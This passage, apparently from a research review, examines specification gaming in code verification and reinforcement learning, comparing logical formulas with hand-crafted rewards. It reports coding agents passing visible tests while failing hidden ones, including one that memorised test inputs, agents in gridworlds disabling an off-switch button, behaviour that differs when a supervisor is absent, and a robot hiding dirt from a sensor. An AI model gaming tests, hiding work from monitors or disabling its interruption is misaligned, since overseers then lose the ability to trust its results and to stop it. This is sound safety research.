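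Huang and colleagues replace the reference with negative tests. They run the program on some inputs, change the outputs to wrong ones, and reward a contract for rejecting the wrong pairs. For the program that finds the largest number, four such tests are:

| Input | Actual output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Empty list | −1 | 99 |

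A contract that covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element rejects only the result 3, which is one of the four tests. If the contract also covers empty lists and requires the result for a non-empty list to be one of its elements, it rejects 14, 100 and 3. A contract scores 0.5 for compiling and verifying, plus up to 0.5 for the share of tests it rejects, so these two score 0.625 and 0.875. To score 1, a contract must also specify the result for an empty list.

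The reward must include verification, because the contract "ensures false" rejects every wrong output but also every right one. When Huang and colleagues removed the verification part for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of wrong outputs its contracts rejected rose from 22.2 to 29.4 percent, but fewer contracts verified than before reinforcement learning. They also give no reward for obviously vacuous contracts, because "ensures true" would otherwise earn 0.5, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed to verify would earn only 0.2.

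A 7-billion-parameter model wrote contracts for 232 long programs not used in training. Its contracts rejected 24.3 percent of the wrong outputs, compared with 18.2 percent before reinforcement learning and 17.6 percent with the reference-based reward. The share that verified at the first attempt nearly doubled, to 10.4 percent. The method is an improvement, but about three quarters of the wrong outputs still got through. Each program has only about a dozen tests, which a language model proposed, so even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a contract is complete.

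A more basic limitation is that the method treats the program's own outputs as correct. If the program has a bug, the contract with the highest score describes the bug. The method also can't directly repair a contract like Cowbell Packing's, which is written before any program exists. Someone would have to supply the correct outputs from another source.

### Comparison with ordinary unit tests

Most language models that write code train on unit tests, which check whether a program gives the expected results on particular inputs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how well such tests predict whether a program works. They gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as single commands in a database. Hidden tests used the same features in combination, as the written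 task description required.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, the gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how it searched for solutions. Gaps tended to be larger on larger tasks. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero. Longer searches did not reliably help.

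Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking. The gap includes deliberate exploits, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, and programs whose parts didn't work together. Both kinds of program score well but fail the intended task, though the second kind could result from incompetence as much as from pressure to pass the tests.

Better tests can eliminate some loopholes. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) compared two checkers on 20 short programs, 16 of them wrong. A checker that used only visible tests and trusted the program's printed output accepted all 16, while a stricter one with hidden tests rejected them all. These were toy tasks with planted errors, so they show the mechanism but not how often it occurs in practice.

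A program that memorises a few test inputs can pass those tests, but it can't satisfy an exact contract, because the proof must hold for every input. A weak contract can be easier to satisfy than a single test. A single cowbell-packing test with a positive expected answer would have rejected the program that always returned 0. Using both catches errors that either alone would miss, since tests check exact outputs on a few inputs and a contract covers every input but may allow wrong outputs.

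Ma and colleagues asked their model to repair faults in real Python projects. The model had to write a small program that captured the required behaviour, prove that it met a contract, and then change the project's own code, which was checked with hidden tests. After training, 88.1 percent of attempts had a complete proof, but only 72.5 percent passed the hidden tests. The proof covers only the small program, so some of these failures may come from the step between that program and the project's code rather than from a weak contract. Before training, the figures were 76.1 and 59.6 percent. Training raised both rates but narrowed the gap between them only slightly, from 16.5 points to 15.6.

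## Whether trained policies use the clauses they satisfy

Tan found holes in Dafny contracts by reading the programs that satisfied them. Training an agent on a temporal logic formula produces a policy instead of a readable program, and its runs may satisfy a clause that never affected the agent's behavior. Bacchiani measured how often this happened with policies trained in nine small worlds and tried to find the reason in each world.

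### Scoring a clause

The score applies the hardware engineers' vacuity test to one run at a time. In FrozenLake, the formula is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

where "act" marks the square that creates a duty to reset. Replacing "reset" with "false" turns the last clause into G ¬act. If a successful run also satisfies this stricter formula, the reset made no difference. The vacuity score of a policy is the share of its successful runs in which that happens:

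V = P(the run satisfies the stricter formula | the run satisfies the original)

If 80 of 100 runs satisfy the original formula, and the agent never steps on the "act" square in 60 of those 80, then V is 60/80 = 0.75. The 20 failed runs don't count, because a policy that keeps failing shouldn't get credit for using the clause. V is undefined for a policy that never satisfies the formula.

A policy may score 1 only because there is no other way to succeed in its world. Bacchiani therefore calculates a floor, the lowest V that any policy could have while still satisfying the formula with at least a given probability. A floor of 1 means the clause is irrelevant in that world, while a floor of 0 means that a policy with a score of 1 had an alternative.

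Bacchiani's second comparison is between a policy and other trained policies that did about equally well, meaning that their probability of satisfying the formula is within 0.02 of the policy's own and their task reward is within 5 percent of the full range. Bacchiani subtracts the average V of these other policies from the policy's V. A positive difference means that the policy makes the clause irrelevant more often than the others do on average.

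The floor has to cover every possible policy, which is practical only in a small world. Bacchiani's worlds are small enough for software to calculate the floor exactly, by trying every plan or solving a set of linear constraints. In a larger world, both comparisons would be estimates from samples.

The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, using one of three rewards: the world's own task reward, a sparse acceptance reward, or a graded reward that adds potential-based shaping for progress towards satisfying the formula. Episodes had a fixed maximum length, and rewards were not discounted.

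### Two routes across the lake

The FrozenLake map has two eight-move routes to the goal that avoid the holes. One crosses the "act" square and later the "reset" square, while the other never crosses "act". Both satisfy the formula every time and earn the same task reward, so the usual measures don't distinguish them. The floor is 0 because the first route actually uses the reset clause.

Bacchiani trained 50 policies under each reward, starting from different random seeds:

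| Reward | Average difference from matched policies | 95% interval | Policies that avoided "act" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse acceptance | +0.237 | 0.145 to 0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| World's own reward | −0.073 | −0.190 to 0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Graded | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

The last column makes the differences easier to interpret. The world is deterministic, so a policy that always takes the same route has a V of 0 or 1. Bacchiani reports that 44 of the sparse policies were above their peers. The other two counts are those that reproduce the published averages. One policy trained on the world's own reward never satisfied the formula and has no score.

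Under the sparse reward, 88 percent of policies avoided the duty, compared with about half under the graded reward. Bacchiani's proof about shaping shows that the two rewards have the same best policies, so the way the learner received the reward influenced which of these equally good policies it chose.

Bacchiani doesn't explain the direction of the effect, but the sparse result has a plausible explanation. Early in training, a run that happens to cross "act" earns nothing unless it also finds "reset", while a run that misses "act" only needs to reach the goal. More of the first successes will therefore come from runs that avoid "act", and the agent repeats what worked. The world's own reward doesn't depend on the reset, so it doesn't create this bias.

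Wiewiora (2011) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, in Q-learning, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the table with different values. The graded reward thus changes the agent's initial estimates of which squares are promising, and those estimates can determine which of two equally good routes it settles on.

Bacchiani repeated the experiment with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, with other learning rates and exploration schedules, and with a related algorithm called SARSA, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one setting. But this was the only one of the nine worlds where equally successful policies differed in this way depending on their reward. The experiment therefore shows that the effect exists but gives little evidence of how common it is.

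It is also unclear whether avoiding a clause's trigger is worse than triggering the clause and complying with it. Bacchiani advises engineers to prefer the policy that exercises the clause, or to retrain towards it, because a policy that avoids the trigger has not shown what it does once the duty arises. For the delivery robot, that would mean preferring a robot that spills and cleans up to one that never spills. His other suggestion, to add tests that force the trigger to occur, is better. Engineers would test the robot by pouring water in front of it.

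### Clauses that the reward did not affect

In Taxi, a grid game in which the agent picks up and drops off a passenger, Bacchiani added a clause that requires a visit to a maintenance point after a warning. All fifteen policies completed the trip within 22 steps and avoided the place where the warning occurs, so they satisfied the maintenance clause vacuously. This is decent evidence that the reward makes little difference here, but with only five seeds for each reward, it doesn't prove that the map rules out a successful trip with maintenance.

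OfficeWorld requires the agent to deliver coffee and mail to an office without damaging decorations. Avoiding the decorations takes no extra steps, so every policy did so, whichever reward it was trained on. The agent may collect the coffee and the mail in either order, and the formula joins the two orders with "or". All the policies satisfied the formula and earned the same task reward. Roughly half collected the coffee first and the rest collected the mail first, leaving the other order unused, with no clear difference between the rewards. This vacuity is harmless because a designer who writes "or" expects one of the options to go unused.

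In the water tank task, by contrast, the switching clauses mattered in every successful run. A controller opens and closes a valve to keep the tank from overflowing or running dry, and after each switch it must stay in the new mode for a few steps. The tank's physics requires switching, so the controller can't satisfy these clauses by never switching. Both logical rewards produced policies that almost always satisfied the formula. The best policy for the tank's own reward earns more of that reward but violates the formula more often.

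### Tasks that some rewards failed to teach

In five worlds, the rewards differed in whether they reliably produced a policy that satisfied the formula. Two are grids from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), where a robot must visit coloured regions in a fixed order while avoiding walls and either bombs or a moving opponent. The other three are from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small worlds that each isolate one safety problem. The table shows how many training runs produced a policy that satisfies the formula as often as the world allows.

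| World | World's own reward | Sparse acceptance | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured regions, 9 by 9 | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| Coloured regions, 15 by 9 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Absent Supervisor | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Whisky and Gold | 27 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Safe Interruptibility | at most 3 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

On the coloured grids, training with the graded reward took at most 3,000 episodes. Training with the sparse reward had still failed after 2 million episodes, and training with the environment's own reward had still failed after 1 million. An agent that moves at random almost never visits every region in order, so a reward that arrives only at the end gives it nothing to learn from. Wiewiora similarly notes that if starting values are too low, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the environment.

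These failures don't show that the tasks need a reward computed from a formula. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, an ordinary Q-learner reached the highest score on the 9-by-9 grid with a reward for completing the tour and a penalty for violations. It may matter that Bacchiani's table, unlike that Q-learner's, has a separate entry for every time step, so an agent that learns the right move at step 10 has to learn it again for step 11. A designer could also add shaping rewards by hand, for instance for each region visited in the right order.

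In Whisky and Gold, the agent gets 5 extra points for drinking whisky on the way to a reward of 50, but drinking makes most of its later actions random. The environment's reward already favours staying sober, and the agents learned to do so with more training. The formula, F goal ∧ G ¬whisky, only helped them learn this faster.

Absent Supervisor tests whether an agent behaves the same when nobody is watching. A short route to the goal crosses a tile that deducts 30 points only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half of all episodes. Leike and colleagues want the agent to always take the long route. Every policy trained on the world's own reward or the sparse reward satisfied the formula in only half of episodes, while every policy trained on the graded reward always satisfied it.

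But the formula for this world has a hole:

F goal ∧ G(supervisor_absent → ¬punishment)

Here "punishment" has to mean stepping on the tile, since the agent loses no points there when the supervisor is away. The clause forbids the tile only when the supervisor is away. An agent that crosses the tile when the supervisor is present and avoids it otherwise therefore always satisfies the formula, even though it behaves differently when watched, which is what the test is meant to detect. A logical reward ignores the 30-point penalty, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid the tile under supervision. The shorter formula G ¬punishment, which forbids the tile at all times, would have been correct. Bacchiani reports how often the policies satisfied the formula but not how often they crossed the tile in front of the supervisor, so the perfect result doesn't establish that the policies did what Leike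 and colleagues wanted.

### Removing a clause and retraining

Bacchiani proves that deleting a clause, retraining and comparing the two policies can mislead an engineer about whether the clause influenced training. Any run that satisfies the full formula also satisfies the formula without the clause, so a policy that satisfies the first with probability 1 does the same for the second. Training on either formula can then produce that policy, under the sparse or the graded reward.

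Without its reset clause, for example, the lake formula is F goal ∧ G ¬hole. Both eight-move routes are perfect with or without the clause. The two training runs may therefore end on different routes only because of how the learner broke a tie, and even if they end on the same route, the clause may still have influenced other runs.

The deletion may also be a bad experiment for reasons visible in the formula. Bacchiani checked 173 published specifications, 149 from DeepLTL, a method for training one agent to follow many formulas, and 24 from work on reward machines. He used software to check all 4,526 places where part of a formula could be weakened for problems, such as a change that makes the whole formula trivial or has the same effect as a change elsewhere. Only 631, about 14 percent, had none of these problems.

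That figure should be interpreted carefully, because 3,482 of the places had at least the second problem, which often has a harmless cause. For example, replacing "goal" with "true" in F goal has the same effect as replacing the whole of F goal with "true". An experiment then can't attribute a difference to one part rather than the other, but it may still show whether the clause as a whole matters. Bacchiani trained no agents on these 173 specifications, so the check shows how hard it is to isolate parts of a formula and doesn't measure how often policies satisfy them vacuously.

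To confirm that a better experiment can detect an influence, Bacchiani trained agents in FrozenLake on two incompatible formulas, one that required a visit to "act" and one that forbade it. In all 50 runs for each formula, the agents learned to satisfy it. A statistical measure of how differently the two groups moved was 0.618, of which chance variation between seeds would explain only 0.026. This shows that formulas can influence training, although the test was deliberately easy because no policy could satisfy both formulas.

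### The off-switch

The result that seems to favor logical specifications most comes from Safe Interruptibility, a task in which a robot must walk down a corridor to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. One tile in the corridor stops the robot with probability 0.5, and it then stands still and loses points until the episode ends. The robot can prevent this by first stepping on a button that disables the interruption. Leike and colleagues want it to leave the button alone because people may need to stop it.

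According to Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, the direct route takes 8 steps and the route over the button takes 12. With the limit of 100 steps that Leike and colleagues set, the expected rewards are:

- without the button: 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29
- with the button: 50 − 12 = 38

The world's own reward therefore strongly favours disabling the interruption, and 47 of Bacchiani's 50 agents learned to do it. None of the 100 agents trained on the two logical rewards did. Those agents reached the goal in half of episodes, the most possible without using the button.

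Those agents trained on F goal ∧ G ¬button_pressed, while the world's own reward doesn't mention the button, so the comparison changes both the notation and the list of requirements. Bacchiani didn't train agents on F goal alone, but pressing the button satisfies that formula with probability 1, while leaving it alone does so with probability 0.5. An agent that learned the formula well would therefore disable the interruption, as the others did.

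The theorem about deleted clauses doesn't apply here, because no policy satisfies the full formula with probability 1. Retraining on F goal would have been a valid and informative experiment, as would adding a penalty for the button to the world's own reward. By the figures above, any penalty over 67 points makes the direct route the better choice. Leike and colleagues suggest teaching the agent to associate disabling an interruption with a negative reward.

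Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a penalty of this kind in a different small environment. A cleaning robot could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, where a sensor could not detect it. When trained on the sensor's readings, the robot hid two pieces of dirt and delivered none. After Osei added a penalty for covering dirt and for ending the episode while holding dirt, it hid none and delivered two of the four pieces, though it still ended the episode holding a third. The experiment did not use temporal logic. The second robot also trained for longer and learned partly from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

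Gallego's results with language models, rather than trained agents, suggest the same thing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 planned routes through the same off-switch world. It took the route over the button when it was given fixed instructions or a chance to reflect on its rewards. When it instead received a one-bit warning after each dangerous action and wrote itself rules in plain English between rounds, it ended up on the direct route in all three repetitions. Results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash were too variable to show a difference. For Claude, a sentence naming the hazard was enough to change the route, but somebody had to build a warning system that flagged the button as dangerous.

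A model can also behave well at the off-switch for the wrong reason. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran four language models in this world, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking got the best safety score. Its written reasoning showed that it had walked onto the interruption tile because it mistook the tile for an object to collect. Those runs would still have satisfied a clause such as G ¬button_pressed.

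The hazards in all three safety worlds were public knowledge years before Bacchiani wrote formulas for them. Leike and colleagues gave each world a hidden score for the behaviour they wanted, and warned that agents "trained by peeking" at it "would not constitute progress". Writing G ¬button_pressed uses the same knowledge as that score. This is legitimate for Bacchiani's purpose of finding out what role a given clause plays, but it makes the 47-to-0 result weak evidence about designers who don't yet know what the hazard is.

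## Experiments comparing logical and hand-crafted rewards

Several groups have trained agents on a formula and on a hand-crafted reward for the same task, and most report better results with the formula. To detect specification gaming, however, researchers have to report both how well an agent scored on its own reward and how well it did the intended task, judged by a standard other than the rewards being compared. Bacchiani's off-switch result is inconclusive because the button appeared in the formula but not in the hand-crafted reward.

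### Judging by the formula itself

Li and colleagues ran one of the earliest comparisons, using a simulated arm with three joints that moves in a plane. In the first task, the tip of the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. Li and colleagues wrote all three rewards:

- **Logical:** the robustness of F G(d < 0.2) ∧ G(o₁ > r₁ ∧ o₂ > r₂), where d is the distance to the goal, o₁ and o₂ are the distances to the obstacles, and r₁ and r₂ are the obstacles' radii.
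- **Discrete:** 5 points near the goal, −2 inside an obstacle and 0 elsewhere.
- **Continuous:** −c₁d + c₂(o₁ + o₂), with weights c₁ and c₂ chosen by a systematic search.

The researchers trained each version with four random seeds. Because the rewards have different scales, they compared all the agents by robustness, which meant that the agent trained with the logical reward was tested on the same formula it was trained on. The logical reward did best, although the continuous one came close.

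In the second task, the arm had to visit three goals in a fixed order without returning to any of them. The logical reward won by a wide margin, and the discrete reward taught the arm nothing useful. But here the test is stricter than the task. The rule against revisiting a goal became

G(at_goal → X G ¬at_goal)

which forbids the arm from being at the goal even one step later. An arm that pauses at the first goal for two steps and then visits the others in order has done what the English description asks, but it violates the formula. The continuous reward does pay the arm for moving away from a goal it has already visited, but neither hand-crafted reward requires it to leave within one step. The test therefore holds those agents to a stricter rule than the one they trained on.

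The continuous reward is also a weak baseline, because it increases without limit as the arm moves away from the obstacles. Suppose both obstacles are close to the goal, c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 0.6. If the arm moves one unit directly away from all three, it loses 1 for leaving the goal but gains 1.2 for leaving the obstacles, so its reward rises. A designer could avoid this by rewarding closeness to the goal and penalizing the arm only when it enters an obstacle, but Li and colleagues didn't test that combination.

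Krsmanović and Finkbeiner used more runs, with 20 seeds for each of six specifications. Their behaviour trees join temporal formulas with operators such as "first this, then that", and the agent learns the branches before the whole tree. In the hardest task, a moving point had to reach a target without entering any hazards. Their agents satisfied the specification in 64 percent of episodes, compared with 14 percent for the best of five other methods and none for the other four. Those five methods used either other logical approaches or a reward of 1 for completing the task, so the experiment didn't test carefully shaped hand-crafted rewards. The results are good evidence that the structure of a specification can help an agent learn. However, the experiment can't detect gaming of the specification, because any run that satisfies the specification counts as a success.

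The test can also favour one reward less directly. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) sorts requirements into safety, reaching the target, and comfort, and shapes the reward to put the more important classes first. It reports better behaviour and faster learning than with other rewards, including the tasks' own hand-crafted ones. However, its main score ranks the same three classes in the same order, which favours a reward built on that ranking.

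### Toast, a drifting cart and a drone

Li and colleagues' test on a physical robot is more informative, because anyone can see whether the bread is in the toaster. A Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread in the slot without touching the table or the toaster. The formula also required the gripper to stay closed until it reached the slot and open afterwards. The hand-crafted reward was

−c₁ · (distance to slot) + c₂ · (distance to toaster) − c₃ · (gripper error)

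where the gripper should be closed until it has come within 3 centimetres of the slot and open from then on. Li and colleagues wrote both rewards and tuned the three weights by hand, because an exhaustive search on a real robot was impractical. After 80 rounds of training with ten attempts each, they ran the policy from each reward ten times. The policy trained on the formula succeeded every time. The other had not learned the task, because it never learned when to open the gripper.

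This is a clear success for the formula, but it compares only one policy for each reward, and parts of the losing reward conflict. The slot is in the toaster, so a gripper that approaches the slot usually loses some of the reward for staying away from the toaster. Li and colleagues also report only the losing policy's robustness, not its score on its own reward. If that score was also low, the policy failed to learn and did not game its reward.

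Their paper also contains a small error that shows how hard such rewards are to check by eye. For the clause G ¬(table ∨ toaster), the printed reward takes the larger of the two safety margins at each step, although the paper's rules require the smaller. Since the gripper can't be in both regions at once, the printed version would be satisfied even if the gripper hit the toaster. Li and colleagues say the reward is generated automatically from the formula, so this is probably only a misprint.

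Balakrishnan and Deshmukh wrote their cart-pole formula partly to stop the cart from drifting sideways. They measured how long the pole stayed up, to a maximum of 500 steps, and how much reward the agent collected. The agent trained on the formula kept the pole up for longer early in training. But the pole can stay up for all 500 steps while the cart drifts slowly, so this measure can't show whether the formula reduced drift, and they don't report drift itself.

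In their second test, a simulated drone had to fly to a random point. This time the hand-crafted reward came from another team's published work and had tuned weights for distance, tilt, rotation and speed. The formula required the drone always to come within 5 centimetres of its target within 5 seconds while rotating no faster than 5 degrees per second. The agent trained on the formula learned faster and reached a higher normalised reward. But Balakrishnan and Deshmukh normalised the results because the two rewards had very different scales, so the curves don't show which drone flew closer to its target. Both tests averaged several random seeds, but the paper doesn't give the number.

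### Twelve tasks with a hidden score

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, come closest to an independent test. They compared three rewards on 12 standard tasks. The first was the hand-crafted reward that came with each task, which they modified only for cart-pole. The second came from formulas that are either true or false, and the third from graded formulas with values from 0 to 1. At the end of each episode, a separate function scored how much of the task the agent had completed. The agents never saw this score. For each reward, they ran the six grid worlds 500 times and the other six tasks ten times.

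| Task | Hand-crafted | True-or-false formulas | Graded formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Cart-pole | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3% | 84.4% | 85.0% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8% | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
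| Island Navigation | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Sokoban | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% |

The hand-crafted reward came first in nine of the 12 tasks. The other comparisons had the opposite result, even though Adalat and Belardinelli wrote both the formulas and the score in this one. In cart-pole, for example, the score averages how upright the pole is and how close the cart is to a target position. The graded formulas use the same two quantities, which should help the agent trained on them. Cart-pole is also the fairest of the 12 comparisons, because the researchers modified the usual reward to include a bonus for being near a target position. The hand-crafted reward still came first in that task, by 11 points.

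These percentages are averages over all of training, so they combine how fast an agent learned with how well it performed by the end. An agent that fails completely for the first half of training and succeeds every time after that would score 50 percent. The low scores for the true-or-false formulas therefore partly reflect the difficulty of learning from sparse rewards rather than specification gaming.

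The Sokoban puzzle comes closest to testing for an unwanted shortcut, because the shortest route to the goal pushes a box irreversibly into a corner. The task's own reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up, while the formulas penalize pushing it against a wall or into a corner. The graded formulas led by only three points. As with the off-switch, they included a requirement that the rival reward lacked.

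### A formula that pays the agent to wait

The large gap in Island Navigation may have a more interesting cause. The agent has to cross an island to a goal without stepping into the water. The logical reward consists of three formulas, each with a weight:

- G ¬in_water, weight 100
- F at_goal, weight 50
- G true, weight −1

At every step, the software adds each formula's current value, multiplied by its weight, to the agent's reward. The third formula is therefore a time penalty of 1 per step, and the first adds 100 for every step on which the agent has stayed dry so far.

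Reaching the goal ends the episode, so it also ends these payments. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Adalat and Belardinelli used, an agent that stays on dry land and never goes to the goal collects about

99 / (1 − 0.9) = 990

An agent that reaches the goal on its fifth step receives a reward of 99 for each of the first four steps and 149 for the last, a discounted total of about 438. Every route to the goal earns less than waiting, because reaching the goal gives a final reward of 149 in place of continuing rewards with a discounted total of 990.

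The results are consistent with this loophole. The score depends on how close the agent is to the goal when the episode ends, and the maximum distance is 12 squares. An agent that stops three squares away would score 75 percent, and the agents trained on formulas averaged 76 to 77 percent. This isn't proof, because the average also includes early episodes in which agents fell into the water, and Adalat and Belardinelli don't report where the agents ended up. They do report that agents settled on a worse policy with either logical reward than with the hand-crafted one.

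The loophole closely resembles the pickup loop, in which a robot earns more reward by repeating a sub-goal than by delivering the parcel. The individual formulas are reasonable, but rewarding a safety condition at every step and adding that reward to others in a weighted sum creates the problem. A sparse acceptance reward for F at_goal ∧ G ¬in_water would not have this loophole.

Other formulas in the same paper also differ from what they were probably meant to say. In Taxi, the true-or-false version attaches a penalty of 50 to

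G(drop_off ∧ ¬has_passenger)

This holds only if the taxi has tried to drop off a missing passenger at every step so far, so the penalty would almost never apply. In Pendulum, the true-or-false version defines "stabilised" as a rotation speed of exactly 1, although a stable pendulum should have a speed of 0. Some of these errors may be misprints that don't appear in the code. But specialists wrote these short formulas, so the errors are useful evidence about how often people write formulas that don't match their intentions.

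### Trial and error on both sides

People also make systematic mistakes when they write rewards by hand. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched experts in reinforcement learning design rewards for a small simulated task. The experts typically adjusted the reward's numbers by trial and error. The study found that this process can overfit a reward to the learning algorithm, so a reward that works well with one algorithm or group of settings may work badly with another. The experts also tended to judge how good each state and action was individually, although the agent maximises the total reward over time, and some of their rewards favoured the wrong behaviour as a result.

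Giving a reward of 100 for each dry step looks like the second mistake. Staying dry is good at each step, but the rewards for it add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. A designer can make the same mistake with formulas if the software sums each formula's value over the steps.

There appears to be no equivalent study in which people write formulas, train agents on them and revise the formulas after seeing the results. The best available evidence that formulas also need tuning comes from Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*. They trained six simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper and a humanoid, to move forward without falling. The hopper's formula says that it must exceed a certain value of forward progress within a short time, while staying above a minimum height and not tilting too far. The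 researchers tried four thresholds for forward progress:

| Threshold | Distance covered | Tests that met the safety clause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 100 of 100 |
| 0.5 | 20.7 | 100 of 100 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0 of 100 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0 of 100 |

A hopper trained with a threshold of 0.5 moved well, but one trained with a threshold of 1 always fell. Both values look reasonable in the formula, and the designer could only find out which one worked by training with each. The weights of a hand-crafted reward also have to be tested by training.

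Singh and Saha's main experiment compared five ways of calculating robustness. The usual method takes the smallest margin, so an improvement in any other clause earns nothing. Their own method averages the margins and subtracts a penalty that grows with δ, the gap between the largest and the smallest:

(ρ₁ + … + ρₙ − δ · erf(0.3δ)) / n

Here ρ₁ to ρₙ are the n margins, and erf is a function that rises smoothly from 0 towards 1. All six robots moved farther with this reward than with the usual one. The humanoid, for example, covered 26.8 units instead of 6.7.

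The new reward was the most successful logical reward in the experiment, but a positive value no longer guarantees that the formula is satisfied. If one clause fails by 0.2 and two others hold by 1, the formula is violated and its usual robustness is −0.2, but the new reward is about +0.44. A large margin on speed can therefore make up for tilting too far, which is the kind of trade-off that advocates of logic wanted to rule out. This did little harm in the tests, where the five robots with safety clauses met them in at least 99 of 100 runs.

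Singh and Saha used each robot's standard hand-crafted reward as an additional test, and their method scored highest on it for all six robots. But they didn't include an agent trained on that reward, so the experiment doesn't directly compare formulas with hand-crafted rewards. They also tuned their method's two settings on these robots, while the rival methods kept settings from earlier papers.

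### A measured gap between sensor and task

Osei's cleaning robot experiment gives the clearest measurement of gaming among these experiments, but it tests a constraint added to a gameable reward, not temporal logic. The robot hid dirt under a rug until a penalty removed the incentive to do so. It finished with a sensor score of 23 with or without the penalty, but delivered dirt to the bin only with the penalty.

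The environment is simple enough for an exact account of the difference. Each piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view is in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot's grip. If the penalty counts one point for each piece in the last two groups, then over an episode

gain in sensor score = deliveries + penalty points

In training, each penalty point reduced the robot's reward by 2, while hiding a piece of dirt raised the sensor score by only 1, so hiding dirt no longer increased the total reward. Osei also proves that if the software stops an episode after K penalty points, the number of deliveries is at least the gain in sensor score minus K. The experiment didn't test this stricter version.

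This exactness depends on knowing in advance every way to fool the sensor. If the robot could also push dirt under a cupboard, the equation would fail and the penalty would not cover that action. A formula would have the same weakness. A robot that covers everything with rugs satisfies "Eventually no square looks dirty" when the formula is evaluated with the same sensor, and adding G ¬cover rules out only the trick that the designer already knows about.

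The evidence is also thin. Osei trained both robots on a single five-by-five layout, and the figures for the first robot are slightly inconsistent. The sensor score starts at 20, so a final score of 23 means three pieces of dirt disappeared from view, but the check of the equation lists only two.

### No direct test of gaming

No published experiment appears to have measured how often agents game temporal logic formulas and hand-crafted rewards, using a standard independent of both. Adalat and Belardinelli used a separate score but didn't look for gaming, while Osei measured gaming without using formulas. The other experiments mostly show which reward agents learn from faster, or which agent better satisfies the formula that one of them trained on.

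The effort put into each reward also makes the results hard to interpret. Researchers who propose a logical method have more reason to refine their formula than the hand-crafted reward they compare it with. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the same people wrote both rewards, and the formula performed better. In Adalat and Belardinelli's, the hand-crafted rewards mostly came from earlier designers, and the formulas usually performed worse. Two sets of experiments are too few to establish that effort explains the difference, but it explains it at least as well as any general advantage of logic.

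Hindsight affects these comparisons as it did Bacchiani's. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh knew about the drifting cart before they wrote their formula, and the problem with the Sokoban box was already publicly known. If a formula includes this knowledge and the reward it is compared with predates it, the comparison measures the value of the knowledge.

The tasks are also too small to provoke much gaming. The island has 48 squares, and each agent there had at most 2,000 episodes of 100 steps. By contrast, the boat in CoastRunners had a large world with many ways to score. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better algorithm may exploit a flaw that a poorer one would miss, and this applies to formulas as well as to rewards. If small agents in small worlds find few loopholes in a formula, that is weak evidence of what stronger agents would find.

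A fairer experiment would give two groups of designers the same description of a task and the same amount of time. One group would write formulas and the other would write rewards, and both could use the same memory of past events. The researchers would then train strong agents on both, and people who had seen neither the formulas nor the rewards would judge the resulting behaviour. The researchers would also record each agent's score on its own objective, to distinguish agents that gamed the objective from agents that never learned the task.

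## Whether people can tell what a formula allows

Advocates of logical specifications say that designers can inspect a formula before they train an agent on it. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviews a decade of research on temporal logic for evidence of this. It identifies 25 papers claiming that people can interpret formal specifications. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors, so Siu, Leahy and Mann ran a test themselves.

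### Judging rules for capture the flag

The 62 participants came from the general public and from research groups in formal methods. They judged rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which blue robots had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red robots that stood still. Each question showed a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators. F[0,10] goal, for example, means that the robot reaches the goal within 10 time steps. Participants had to choose one of three answers:

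- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
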